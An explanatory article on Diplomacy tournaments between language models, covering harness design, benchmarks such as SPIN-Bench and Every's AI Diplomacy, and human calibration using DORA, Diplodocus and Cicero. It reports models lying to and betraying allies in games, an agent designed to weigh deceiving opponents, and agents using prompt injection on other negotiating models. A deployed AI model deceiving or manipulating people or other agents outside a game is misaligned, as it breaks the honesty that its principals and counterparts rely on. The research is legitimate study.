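# What Diplomacy tournaments between language models can show without human players

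## How Diplomacy works and how language models are made to play it

Diplomacy is a board game of negotiation and conquest for seven players, designed by Allan B. Calhamer in the 1950s. The board is a map of Europe just before the First World War. The game uses no dice, and players advance by making agreements with one another and sometimes by breaking them. Since 2024, researchers and companies have had language models, the text-producing AI systems behind chatbots, play all seven sides, and have reported which models play best, which cooperate and which betray. Humans have seldom played in these games. How much researchers can learn about the models from these games depends partly on the rules and partly on the software that connects the models to the game.

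### The rules

Each player controls one of seven powers: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 34 provinces marked as supply centres, and under Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008) the first power to hold 18 of them wins. Each supply centre also supports one unit, an army or a fleet, so a power that captures centres can build more units to capture others. Every power starts with three centres and three units, except Russia, which has four of each. The other twelve centres start unowned, and once they are taken, a power can gain a centre only by taking it from another power. Many games end without a winner. The players can agree to a draw, which is shared equally by everyone who still has a piece on the board.

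A game year has a Spring turn and a Fall turn, and each begins with negotiation. The rulebook allows half an hour before the first turn and fifteen minutes before each later one. Players may talk privately in small groups, spread rumours, threaten each other or sign documents, but nothing they say or sign is binding. Then each player secretly writes an order for every unit. All players reveal their orders simultaneously, and the rules determine the result. The only luck is the random assignment of powers at the start. Centres change hands only after the Fall turn, when players also add or remove units to match their new totals.

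A player can order a unit to hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, or support another unit, and can order a fleet at sea to convoy an army across the water. A unit with no order, or an illegal one, holds. Only one unit can occupy a province and every unit has a strength of one, so a lone attacker cannot push out a lone defender, and two equally strong units moving to the same empty province both stay where they were.

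Support breaks these deadlocks. The supporting unit gives up its own move to add one to the strength of another unit's attack or defence, and that unit may belong to a different power. The order has to match the exact move it backs, so a partner who changes plans without notice loses the support. An enemy can also usually cancel the support by attacking the unit that gives it.

A power with three or four units can rarely attack a province with enough of them while also guarding its own. According to Renegade Game Studios' *Quick Start Rules*, no player begins with the force to eliminate another alone. Players therefore make promises to win allies, but a player who lies constantly ends up without any.

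In full press Diplomacy, players negotiate freely. In no press, also called Gunboat, players cannot send messages and have to infer each other's intentions from their moves. An early move into a neighbour's home centre, for instance, often counts as an act of war, according to a comment in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). The two formats are different enough that Meta introduced a separate AI system for each in 2022, Diplodocus for no press and Cicero for full press.

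### One promised support

Suppose that on a Fall turn a Turkish army stands in Rumania, a supply centre that Turkey owns. Russia has a fleet in neighbouring Sevastopol, and Austria has an army in Budapest, which also borders Rumania. Russia cannot take Rumania alone. During negotiation Austria promises to support the Russian attack, and Russia orders its fleet in. In the usual notation, A stands for an army, F for a fleet, S for "supports" and a dash for a move.

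| | Austria keeps the promise | Austria withholds the support |
|---|---|---|
| Russian order | F Sevastopol–Rumania | F Sevastopol–Rumania |
| Austrian order | A Budapest S F Sevastopol–Rumania | A Budapest holds |
| Turkish order | A Rumania holds | A Rumania holds |
| Strength at Rumania | Russia 2, Turkey 1 | Russia 1, Turkey 1 |
| Result | Russia takes Rumania; the Turkish army must retreat or disband | Nobody moves; Turkey keeps Rumania |

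If Austria keeps its word, Russia gains a centre and Turkey loses one, and their numbers of units change to match. If Austria breaks its word, the board stays the same, but Turkey now knows that Russia wants Rumania. Russia finds out what Austria did only when all the orders are revealed, too late to change its own orders that turn. Austria could also support the Turkish army in Rumania, which would give Turkey a two-to-one advantage over Russia.

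The right-hand column has more than one possible explanation. Austria may have lied from the start, changed its mind, or tried to give the support but written the order wrongly, since a unit with an illegal order also holds. The position on the board is the same in each case.

### One turn in the harness

To play these games, a language model needs a harness, which is software that gives it the position as text only, passes messages between the players and turns each reply into orders. The open-source harness AI Diplomacy became public in June 2025 with a series of the same name, in which the newsletter publisher Every livestreamed games between models.

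*How We Made AI Diplomacy Work* (Duffy, 2025) describes an early setup that failed. The builders sent the models long tables of every territory, unit and possible move. Games froze, and the models made random moves, many of them illegal. Then a collaborator, Sam Paech, asked whether a person could play from those tables. A person clearly could not, so the team rewrote everything as plain-text summaries. They also asked what else people keep in mind while playing, and so added a record of each model's relationships and a private diary.

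*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) includes the prompts that the harness sends to a model, so a reader can follow a turn fairly closely, such as Russia's in the position above.

An existing game engine tracks the position and applies the rules. The harness uses the engine to write a text description for the model playing Russia. This description gives the location of all units, who holds each supply centre, every power's earlier orders and their results, and the year the game will end. It also includes Russia's current goals, relationships and recent diary entries.

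For each Russian unit, the harness adds a local briefing that lists the adjoining provinces, the nearest foreign units and the nearest supply centres that Russia does not own, each with the shortest route. The software computes routes separately for armies and fleets because an army cannot cross water by itself. In the printed sample for the fleet in Sevastopol, Bulgaria is two steps away through the Black Sea. Another printed sample, for an Italian army in Venice, includes Tyrolia among the nearest supply centres, though Tyrolia is not one on the standard map. The error may be in the software or only in the printed sample, but a model given this briefing would have little besides its memory of the game to correct it with.

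**The list of legal orders.** Under each move open to a Russian unit, the sample also names the units that could support it. The army in Budapest is listed under the move from Sevastopol to Rumania, so Russia can see which support to ask for. The paper's main text describes a list of all legal moves, but according to the instructions for writing orders, each model's list covers only moves and supports for its own units. The model must work out supports for other powers' units from the map. Austria's list would therefore not include the support it had promised, and Austria would have to write that order itself.

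**Negotiation.** In each round, all the models write at once. They can send messages privately to one power or openly to everyone, and the harness caps the number of messages. Every's public games allowed each power up to five messages in a negotiation phase, while the paper's benchmark games had three rounds before each set of orders. Three rounds allow only a short exchange. Russia can propose an attack in the first, Austria can accept in the second, and Russia can settle the details in the third, but nobody can answer a message sent in the third round.

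After negotiating, each model must write a diary summary for its own later use. The prompt requires the summary to cover the main agreements, the model's goals and its specific intentions for the coming orders, including the moves it has agreed to and whether it means to carry them out. The prompt also states that the full negotiation log will not be available when the model writes its orders, so the model may then have no record of a promise it left out of the summary.

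In the same reply the model updates a label for each other power: Enemy, Unfriendly, Neutral, Friendly or Ally. Researchers score these from −2 to +2. The conference version of the paper, *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026), describes the label as the model's own answer when the harness prompts it to categorise the relationship. Later prompts include the labels, so a model that has labelled Turkey an Enemy will see that label again before it next writes to Turkey or sends orders against it.

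After negotiating, the model writes out its reasoning, followed by a list of orders in a fixed format. If it takes longer than 30 seconds, or sends something unreadable or an invalid order, the harness tries the request again. If that also fails, the unit holds its position. If a reply fails during negotiation, the model sends no message. Invalid orders were still common in the benchmark despite the retries. The engine resolves the orders of all seven powers together, the results are added to the order history, and the next turn begins. The harness can also run in no-press mode, in which the powers exchange no messages.

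In Softmax's *Cogplomacy*, an online arena for AI players, all the powers write their messages at the same time before each set of moves. Each writes one public message and up to six private letters. A power can attach a formal pledge to a message, for example to support another power or keep out of a province. The software checks the pledge against the power's orders and records a breach as a "stab". If Austria had pledged its support this way, nobody would have needed to interpret the wording of its letter, but the reason for the breach would be no clearer.

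### What a person at the table would not have

The lists and routes take over work that human players do themselves. People have to learn the map and write their own orders, and they make mistakes fairly often. *The Game of Diplomacy*, a guide for human players, warns that many mistakes happen in the heat of battle and that ambiguous orders fail. Players don't get a second attempt at writing them. Completing a game in the harness therefore shows that a model can choose among moves that software has mostly laid out for it, which takes less skill than reading the board. The time limit, however, can put models at a disadvantage. The rulebook gives people up to five minutes to write orders, while a model can lose its turn because its server is slow.

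Message limits probably matter more for conclusions about diplomacy. In fifteen minutes of open conversation, two players can go back and forth many times, check a story with a third player, and return to press the point. They may also overhear other conversations. A model in the benchmark gets three rounds of written messages. It can show that it can make a clear offer or tell a convincing short lie, but it has little room to wear down a doubtful partner or notice that someone is avoiding a question.

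The compulsory diary makes a model state in writing each turn whether it plans to honour its agreements, which no rule requires of human players. A diary entry can help researchers tell a planned betrayal from a botched order, which they cannot do from the board alone. But the question also reminds the model each time that it could break its promises, and it seems quite possible that some models do so more often because they are asked. The relationship labels raise a similar worry, because they reduce a shifting and possibly mixed attitude to one of five words, which is then fed back to the model.

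The harness also sets the models' goals. The standard prompt instructs each power to expand aggressively and avoid passive holds, and wording of this kind changes how models play. The order instructions set 18 supply centres as the objective and add: "Nothing else will do." Under the rulebook, survivors share a draw, which gives human players who know the rules a reason to keep a stable alliance going to the end, but the models' instructions leave this out.

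## The tournaments from 2024 to 2026 and who sat at the table

A harness lets any model play any of the seven powers, so whoever runs a tournament has to decide which models play each other and which power each one plays. Researchers have done this in three main ways, and their choice limits what they can conclude from the results, however many games they run.

In a mixed-model game, several different models hold the seven powers. This comes closest to an ordinary tournament, and it can show which model does best against a particular set of opponents. The opponents matter a great deal, because a model may win by playing well or because a trusting neighbour let it through, and the same play might fail against a warier neighbour. In 2025, Every listed 18 models for its games. Eighteen models can form 31,824 different groups of seven, even before the powers are assigned. No tournament can cover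 more than a small fraction of these, so a ranking from mixed games holds for roughly the field that produced it.

In a fixed-opponent test, each tested model plays the same power against the same six opponents. If one model does better than another, the reason is either the model or chance, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Enough games will show which it is. The result still applies only to those opponents. If all six are copies of one weak model, they share its habits, and a trick that works on one may well work on the rest.

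Researchers can also give all seven powers to copies of a single model. These games can show how often the model breaks promises to copies of itself and, if the copies get different instructions, which instructions work best. They cannot measure the model's strength, because the average copy ends with at most a seventh of the board however well the model plays.

### Richelieu and SPIN-Bench

*Richelieu* (Guan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent of the same name that played against copies of itself for practice and against other programs in the test. The agent runs on a general language model such as GPT-4 or Llama 3 and follows a fixed series of steps each turn. It judges which powers are friends or enemies, sets a short-term goal, compares that goal with similar situations in its memory, negotiates, and then gives orders.

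Richelieu's memory came from self-play. Copies of the agent played all seven powers against one another, and it stored the positions, messages, orders and goals, along with a later assessment of whether each goal had been sensible. None of this required records of human games. Guan and colleagues expected the benefit to level off, because later games add fewer new situations and the agent starts to retrieve near-identical memories. Another limit is that an agent trained against copies of itself learns what works against those copies.

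The test games therefore matter more than the practice games. The main opponent in them was Cicero, Meta's full-press system from 2022, and Guan and colleagues report that Richelieu outperformed it in games with no human players. The result is still indirectly linked to human play, because Meta had entered Cicero in an online league, where it played 40 games against 82 people and ranked in the top 10%. But Cicero learned to negotiate from human games, and it may do worse against a program that doesn't write like a person. Beating Cicero is some evidence that Richelieu is strong, but weaker evidence that it would beat the people Cicero beat.

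Richelieu's designers also built into its steps a question about whether it is necessary to deceive the opponent, so any lies Richelieu told reflect their choices as well as the underlying model.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) released *SPIN-Bench* in March 2025, a broad test of planning and social reasoning that includes Diplomacy, puzzles, chess and the cooperative card game Hanabi. They used a skill test to choose which models would go on to the full Diplomacy games, and a solo test in which a model played against passive powers. The solo test shows whether a model can move its units and take centres when nobody fights back, which helps distinguish poor basic play from poor diplomacy.

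In the full games, Yao and colleagues varied the number of model players from two to five. They reported that as the number grew, orders became less accurate, fewer attacks succeeded and models gained hardly any centres. They took this as a sign that models struggle with complex social situations. The fall in accuracy may support that reading, but the small gains support it much less, because more active players have to share the same 34 centres and each should gain less even if all play perfectly. The small games also leave out much of Diplomacy, since with two players there is no third party to win over.

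The most detailed comparison by Yao and colleagues uses a four-player setting and covers six models: o1, o1-preview, GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each played with and without negotiation. o1 finished with 17 supply centres without negotiation and 10 with it, while GPT-4o went from 15 to 17. Yao and colleagues suggest that intense social interaction disrupted o1's planning. Alternatively, the other players may have used their messages to combine against the strongest player, which is normal in Diplomacy and would reveal little about o1's reasoning.

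Chance is a third possible explanation for o1's drop. The six models' totals without negotiation add up to 70 centres, and a board has only 34, so the figures must come from at least three games. Unless there were many more, one or two bad games could account for much of the drop.

SPIN-Bench also penalizes illegal moves more harshly than the AI Diplomacy harness. A model automatically loses if its move is still illegal after ten retries, whereas in AI Diplomacy the unit just holds. The same model could therefore look hopeless in SPIN-Bench but only passive in AI Diplomacy.

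SPIN-Bench had no human Diplomacy players. Yao and colleagues compared the models' Hanabi scores with 54,977 human games, but made no such comparison for Diplomacy. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to label 1,864 messages from games with six model players, and asked people to check the accuracy of the labels. They also write that the models lack the flexibility of skilled human negotiators, but they had no human Diplomacy games to support this comparison.

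### Every's public games and the France test

Every's AI Diplomacy, launched on 5 June 2025, was a tournament between different language models, streamed on Twitch as entertainment. Seven models played at a time, from a pool of 18 that included o3, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, as well as smaller models such as Gemma 3. Nearly 50,000 people watched, but none of them played.

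The number of games is unclear. Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?* (2025) gives 15 runs, while Every (2025) wrote in its newsletter of 6 June that it had run dozens of games, some lasting up to 36 hours. The figure of 15 may include only completed games, or only those that Every analysed.

The difference matters because the field had 18 models. Fifteen games have 105 seats, or just under six per model if all played equally often. A model with six seats cannot have played all seven powers. Three dozen games would give each model 14 seats, enough to play every power twice, though still against a different set of opponents nearly every time.

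Models changed powers between games. Every noted that DeepSeek R1's manner varied with the country it played, and described a game in which o3, as Italy, kept up its deceptions for more than 40 game years. Every does not explain in the rules on its page how it assigned the powers, so it isn't clear whether some models got better starting positions more often than others.

Every also had reasons to choose memorable games, since one of its stated aims was to make something fun to watch. The best-known stories, such as o3 talking Claude into a coalition and then betraying it, come from single games, so they show only that a model did something once. Estimating how often it does so also requires the games that nobody wrote about.

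The same project soon produced a much more controlled design. Duffy and colleagues released their fixed-opponent test in August 2025, and it appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, a major AI conference, in March 2026. The tested model always played France. Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), played the other six powers. Each tested model played 20 full-press games, which ended no later than the in-game year 1925.

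For these games Duffy and colleagues used plain baseline prompts instead of the more aggressive ones they had developed, in order to see how the models behaved with little coaching. They calculated the score of each game as follows:

Game Score = last year alive + supply centres held in that year + years left before 1925, if the model won

If years are counted from 1900, a model that survives to 1925 with five centres scores 25 + 5 = 30, and a model eliminated in 1912 scores 12. A model that wins in 1915 with 18 centres scores 53: 25 for survival, 18 for its centres and 10 for winning ten years early. Survival counts for so much that a model that never expands, but still has its three original centres in 1925, scores 28, more than twice as much as one that takes risks and is eliminated by 1912.

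It is unclear exactly which models played. The paper gives their number as 13 in one place and 16 in another, and lists about two dozen. The list may include models from the other experiments, since only "selected" models played the France test. Testing one model cost between $15 for Mistral-Small and $250 for o3, which helps explain why Duffy and colleagues stopped at 20 games.

The paper acknowledges the limits of its design: it tests only one power, keeps negotiations short, ends games early and uses opponents that may not represent the full range of play. Larger models scored higher on average, but they were tested only as France against six copies of a small model. The test doesn't show how they would do as Austria or against each other.

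A variation of the test changes the prompt as well as the model. Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* (2025) charts 20 games in which models played France against weaker opponents, under both basic and aggressive instructions. GPT-5 did far better with the aggressive instructions, while Claude Sonnet 4 was already strong with the basic ones. Because the models all played France against the same opponents, this design can separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the model, which Every's public games could not do.

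Duffy and colleagues also developed a method, Critical State Analysis, that avoids playing whole games. They freeze a game at an important moment and replay that single phase 30 to 120 times, changing one thing, such as the instructions to one player. This takes about an eightieth of the text processing that full games to 1930 would need. The method suits questions about a single decision or round of persuasion, but it cannot show whether a model would keep an alliance for ten game years.

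No people took part in any of these experiments. The paper's ethics statement describes all the messages as exchanges between AI systems.

### Diplomacy Arena

In the autumn of 2025 Alex Duffy and Tyler Marques, who had built AI Diplomacy, turned the project into a company, Good Start Labs, according to Every's *Our New Incubation Raised $3.6 Million to Teach AIs to Play Games*. The company makes games for training and testing models, and its Diplomacy environment is called Diplomacy Arena. The announcement described three planned leaderboards: Performance would show which models win, Betrayal which ones turn on their allies, and Prompt Impact how much a prompt changes a model's behaviour.

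Good Start Labs is the maker, and the harness is probably AI Diplomacy, the company's own public software. The company describes its leaderboards only in general terms on its software page, without giving the opponents, the number of games or the scoring formula.

The scores in circulation come from CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena*, a second-hand listing on a site that sells private test environments. It ranks 15 models, with Gemini 3 Pro first at 60%, o3 and Grok 4 Fast at 58%, and the small model AFM-4.5B last at 31%. CodeSOTA labels these percentages "performance" and does not explain the term.

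These percentages cannot be win rates from games among the 15 models. At most one of the seven players can win a game outright, so the average win rate cannot exceed about 14%, and even the last model on the list has more than twice that. The percentages might be win rates against much weaker opponents, or some other score converted to a percentage.

CodeSOTA also lists only the best public result for each model. If Good Start Labs tried some models with several prompts, as a Prompt Impact leaderboard would require, those models had more chances at a high score. The list may be enough to suggest that very small models do worse than large ones, but a two-point gap between Gemini 3 Pro and o3 means little without the number of games.

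### Arenas in 2026

In Softmax's Cogplomacy, the arena that records broken pledges as stabs, Claude plays all seven powers. People compete by writing the prompts that tell Claude how to play. The rankings therefore compare the prompts' strategies and wording, and do not show whether Claude plays better than GPT or Gemini.

The software assigns the powers at random. Players know each other only by the names of their powers, such as France or Russia, so they can't recognise a friend or enemy from an earlier game. One person can enter more than one prompt, and at one point the same entrant held the top two places, with both prompts playing in the same game. Anonymity makes it harder for two such players to help each other, although the entrant could in principle write a secret signal into both prompts.

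Games run continuously, and the arena had reached round 475 when Softmax's page listed these standings. If nobody has won by the turn limit, each player scores by its share of the centres, whereas the rulebook splits a draw equally. A small power can therefore raise its score by taking a centre from its ally on the last turn, so a betrayal at that point may reflect the scoring more than anything about the model.

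Softmax also runs a variant called *Cogiavelli*, in which six model-run powers fight over 24 cities in Renaissance Italy, with money to spend as well as units to move. It uses Diplomacy's rules for resolving orders, but its results can't simply be combined with those from the standard game.

People had a similar role in the Battle of the Bots, a tournament that Every announced for September 2025 with a prize of $1,000. Contestants wrote instructions for a model and then watched it play. They could plan a strategy in advance, but could not answer a suspicious message or change sides when an ally looked weak. These contests test models with human coaches, but the models still negotiate only with each other.

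In September 2026 the X user sensho posted a chart that ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra far ahead of the other models in skill, and Anthropic's Claude models highest in lying and betrayal. The chart's maker, the harness and the number of games remain unknown. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the models played each other or a fixed set of opponents, what instructions their prompts contained, or what counted as a lie.

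The second claim is surprising because Every had described the 2025 Claude models as so peaceful that they lost. Newer Claude models may really behave differently, but a more aggressive prompt could produce the same contrast, and so could a judge that counts every failed order as a broken promise. The chart is weak evidence until someone publishes the games behind it.

| Tournament | Who held the seats | Games and length | What people did |
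|---|---|---|---|
| Richelieu, 2024 (Guan and colleagues) | Copies of Richelieu in practice; Cicero and other programs in tests | Self-play, then test games | Nothing during play |
| SPIN-Bench, March 2025 (Yao and colleagues) | Two to five models; six in the games used to study messages; one in the solo test | Four-player results for six models, with and without negotiation | Checked message labels |
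| AI Diplomacy, June 2025 (Every) | Seven of 18 models at a time, in varying powers | 15 runs or "dozens", up to 36 hours each | Watched |
| France test, August 2025 (Duffy and colleagues) | Tested model as France, Devstral-Small as the other six | 20 per model, to 1925 | Nothing during play |
| Diplomacy Arena, 2025 (Good Start Labs) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Cogplomacy, 2026 (Softmax) | Claude in all seven seats, in random powers | Continuous rounds, with a turn limit | Wrote prompts |
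| Chart posted by sensho, September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

None of the designs with published details has different strong models each play every power against the same field. Seven models could do this in seven games by moving one seat after each game, and ten such rounds would take 70 games. This would still only rank the seven models against one another, but no model could rank higher because it drew an easy country.

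Two studies from the same years did involve people. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) put human players at the table with Cicero for two dozen games, which took more than 200 hours of the players' time. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) had language models write messages for situations from recorded human games and compared them with what people had written. The recorded players could not reply to the models, but the comparison needed no new human games.

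## What human players add to the measurement, and what can replace them

Of the two studies that involved people, one needed them as live opponents and the other needed only a human record for comparison. Both uses count as human calibration, which means tying a measurement to people.

Human players can contribute to the measurement in four ways. As opponents, they help to produce the score by deciding which offers, lies and attacks succeed. Their own scores provide a comparison, so 26% of the points is a good result when the average person at the same tables got 12%. They also supply a baseline for behaviour. Whether a model that breaks 40% of its promises is unusually treacherous depends on how often people break theirs in the same game, counted in the same way. Finally, people can judge what a message meant, for instance whether "I'll look after Rumania" was a promise of support.

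A claim often needs only one of these. Researchers can show that one model takes more centres than another from six copies of Devstral-Small without involving any people. To show that a model would hold its own in a club of human players, they need human opponents, but nobody has to interpret the letters. The claim that a model breaks promises more often than people do needs a human baseline, which could come from old games between people, and probably human judges to decide what counts as a promise. The objection that a tournament had no human players is therefore too vague unless it is tied to a specific claim.

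### Why an order among models may not hold among people

Opponents matter most for rankings, and the argument for having human ones is short:

1. A player's score is an average over the opponents it meets.
2. Models and people differ as opponents, and the difference helps some players more than others.
3. So the order of players by their scores against models need not be their order against people.

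To put this in symbols, let t be a kind of table, meaning six opponents of a certain sort. P(t) is the share of games at such tables, and s(m, t) is the average score of model m there. The tournament score of m is then

S(m, P) = Σ P(t) × s(m, t), summed over all kinds of table.

The organisers set P when they fill the seats. The formula only defines a tournament average, so the argument depends on how models and people differ. If people were simply better players, every model would score lower against them and the ranking would stay the same. The ranking can change only if the change of opponents lowers some models' scores more than others'.

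Suppose there are just two kinds of table. At a trusting table, opponents believe most offers. At a wary table, they check what a player did in the previous game year before they believe anything. Model A makes promises freely and breaks them early, and Model B keeps its alliances. Suppose 80% of tables are trusting when models fill the seats, but only 20% when people do.

| | Trusting table | Wary table | Average among models | Average among people |
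|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 6% | 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 6 = 25.2% | 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 6 = 10.8% |
| Model B | 18% | 16% | 0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × 16 = 17.6% | 0.2 × 18 + 0.8 × 16 = 16.4% |

Model A comfortably wins the tournament between models but loses the one that includes people. The order flips when fewer than about 45% of tables are trusting. More games among models would not reveal this, because they would only make the estimates of 25.2 and 17.6 more precise.

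These numbers are invented, and people might turn out to be the more trusting side. The argument works either way, but it only shows that the order *can* change. The best evidence on whether it is likely to change comes from programs that played without talking.

### DORA and the tables where it failed

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play, starting from random moves and using no human games. On each turn, DORA looked one move ahead and approximated an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. It then learned from the result.

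DORA, an agent trained without human players, averaged 87% of the points in 26 games against top human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. When two players have directly opposed interests, an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent, so an agent can learn one without playing against people. In the full game, seven players need each other's help, and an equilibrium strategy is no longer guaranteed to be safe.

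For the full no-press game, Bakhtin and colleagues seated one copy of an agent with six copies of another. In unfinished games, they scored each player as the square of its number of centres divided by the sum of all players' squares. A power with 10 centres facing three powers with 8 each would get 100 / 292, or 34%. Seven equal players would each average 14.3%.

The other agents all drew on human play. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) introduced DipNet, which learned from more than 150,000 human games. SearchBot starts from a model of human moves and looks one move ahead. A third agent, here called the hybrid, began with human moves and then improved through self-play.

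| One copy of | With six DipNets | With six SearchBots | With six DORAs | With six hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Hybrid | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

DORA got 11.0% of the points against six SearchBots, and SearchBot got 1.1% against six DORAs, both less than an equal share. But SearchBot got nearly half the points against six DipNets, so testing it only against DORA would have made it look hopeless.

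The table also contains a real reversal like the one in the invented example. SearchBot scored more than twice as much as DORA against six DipNets, but against six hybrids it scored 0.5% to DORA's 2.2%. Both of those percentages are small, but the gap between them is several times larger than chance would normally produce.

Poor play cannot be the whole explanation. Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA a second time by the same method, with different random choices during training. One copy from the original run scored 7.5% against six from the new run, and one copy from the new run scored 3.2% against six from the original. The two versions were about equally skilled, yet each scored poorly when it played alone among copies of the other.

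They attribute this to incompatible equilibria, and an attack on Rumania shows how these could arise. Russia's fleet can attack with support from Austria's army, or the army can attack with support from the fleet. Either plan works if both players follow it. If both send support, nobody attacks, and if both attack, neither gets in. A group of players can settle on either plan, and a newcomer used to the other will keep wasting its orders, however good its tactics are.

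DORA still scored well above an equal share against DipNets. Unfamiliar habits therefore don't always ruin a player's results, because tactics are enough when the opponents are weak enough.

### The same agent among people

SearchBot and DipNet only resemble human players. A year later, a team with several of the same researchers tested DORA against actual people. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran 200 no-press games with 62 people, with one agent and six humans in each game. All players were anonymous, and the humans knew that one player was a program but not which one. The organisers paid people by the hour instead of by result to discourage secret teamwork.

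DORA averaged 13% and came 32nd of the 43 players with at least five games. Two versions of a newer agent, Diplodocus, averaged 27% and 26% and came first and third.

Diplodocus also learned by self-play, but with a penalty for straying from human habits. During training, each simulated player tried to maximise

expected score − λ × distance from human play,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A player with a large λ copies people, and one with a small λ mostly plays to win. Diplodocus assumed that its opponents had a range of values and then used a small one itself. In effect it expected human behaviour and looked for good answers to it.

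Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and their comments on DORA fit this account. One wrote that it "seems to misjudge what humans are likely to do" and pointed to a game in which DORA, as Turkey, kept expecting Russia not to attack. Another noted that it attacked too many neighbours at once and didn't allow for the resentment that followed.

DORA's results make it quite plausible that a ranking of language models would change if they played among people, but they don't show by how much. Language models learned from human text, probably including a fair amount of discussion of Diplomacy, so they share a language with people and very likely many of the game's conventions. Games between them should therefore be less foreign to a human player than DORA's games against itself. But free negotiation adds many more ways for players to differ, such as how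 readily they believe an apology or how long they hold a grudge. None of the tournaments from 2024 to 2026 tested the same language models both with and without human players.

### Cicero's forty games

Cicero remains the clearest case of calibration in full-press play. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues trained its language model on messages from 40,408 human games (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022). A separate planning module predicted the other players' actions and chose Cicero's orders, using the same kind of penalty as Diplodocus to stay close to human play.

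Cicero played its 40 league games anonymously on webDiplomacy.net between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and games stopped after the in-game year 1908. Cicero sent 5,277 messages and averaged 25.8% of the points, while its human opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

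Not everyone in the league was an expert, and its scores were noisy. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) lists every player's average. Cicero ranked 10th of 83, but six of the nine people above it had played only once. The one regular player who did better averaged 35% over 11 games. "Human-level" is a fair description for fast games in this league, but slower games with longer and more detailed negotiation might have exposed more of Cicero's mistakes.

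The league also provided a baseline for cooperation, which the score alone does not measure. Brown and colleagues counted how often a support order between two powers matched a move that the other power made. Cicero took part in 2.6 such supports per game, and the human players in 3.5. Cicero scored twice as much as the average person while coordinating less, which fits the later finding of *More Victories, Less Cooperation* that its strength lay mainly in strategy.

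Meta did not tell the players in each game that one of them was an AI, so Cicero scored its 25.8% against people who thought they were playing a person. Brown and colleagues explain that telling them would have made a fair test difficult. In the earlier no-press experiments, several people said they had tried to find the program in order to attack it. People also lied more to Cicero once they recognised it, according to USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024). Human opponents therefore fall into at least two groups, people who think they are playing a person and people who know they are playing an AI, and a model could rank differently against each.

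Human games also take a lot of people's time. Cicero's took 72 hours with six people at each table, or roughly 400 hours of human time for a single system. In the Diplodocus tournament, 50 games per agent still left a standard error (the typical size of an error due to chance) of about four percentage points. With the same noise, separating two models that are five points apart would take some 250 games per model, or about 1,500 human seats for each. Researchers can tell a strong player from a weak one with a manageable number of human games, but they can hardly rank fifteen models that are close together.

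### When models are the right opponents

Supporters of all-model tournaments reply, with good reason, that language models will increasingly deal with other language models, for instance when two companies each use one to agree a price. Human players would be the wrong population for predicting how such talks will go, so a result is no less useful for that purpose if it doesn't carry over to people.

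There is some evidence that negotiation between models has features of its own. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) analysed a large competition in which AI agents bargained with one another. Some agents used prompt injection, which means slipping text into a message that the other model may treat as an instruction. Tests with human opponents would miss this tactic because it has no close human equivalent. But warm agents, which expressed gratitude and asked questions, did better on all the main measures, as one might expect among people. Some of what works on models may therefore work on people too, though the competition could not show which parts.

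The reply justifies an all-model table only if P matches the models that will actually meet. Six copies of Devstral-Small represent very few future business partners, and the two DORA runs show that an agent can be a poor guide even to another trained by the same method. Duffy and colleagues present their results on deception mainly as a warning about AI systems manipulating other AI systems, a question their games can address. For future work, they call for human opponents or a more diverse set of AI opponents, and the latter would probably help more with this question.

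### Programs that imitate people

When the question is about people and human games cost too much, researchers can train programs on human games and use those as opponents. This has worked rather well in no-press Diplomacy. Before their human tournament, Bakhtin and colleagues tested their agents against a mixed population of eight programs that all relied on a model of human moves. Four agents then played people.

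| Agent | Score among the programs | Score among people |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% ± 1 | 26% ± 4 |
| Diplodocus-High | 28% ± 1 | 27% ± 4 |
| BRBot | 18% ± 1 | 23% ± 4 |
| DORA | 13% ± 1 | 13% ± 3 |

Against both programs and people, the two versions of Diplodocus scored well ahead, BRBot (trained to do as well as possible against a program that imitates people) came third, and DORA came last. The two versions of Diplodocus changed places, but their scores were too close to separate in either setting. Only four agents were compared, and Diplodocus had an advantage among programs that partly shared its design, so the human games were a necessary check. The results do suggest that a varied population of imitators can stand in for human opponents fairly faithfully in games without communication.

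The method stops working when players exchange messages. Brown and colleagues tested versions of Cicero one at a time against six programs that imitated human moves and messages, with 280 games per pairing. The standard version scored 32%, and a version that sent about four times as many messages scored 50%. The content of the messages hardly mattered. When the researchers switched off the filters that removed nonsense, the score rose slightly, apparently because more messages got through. Against six copies of Cicero itself, the version that sent more messages scored 15.7%, barely above an equal share of 14.3%.

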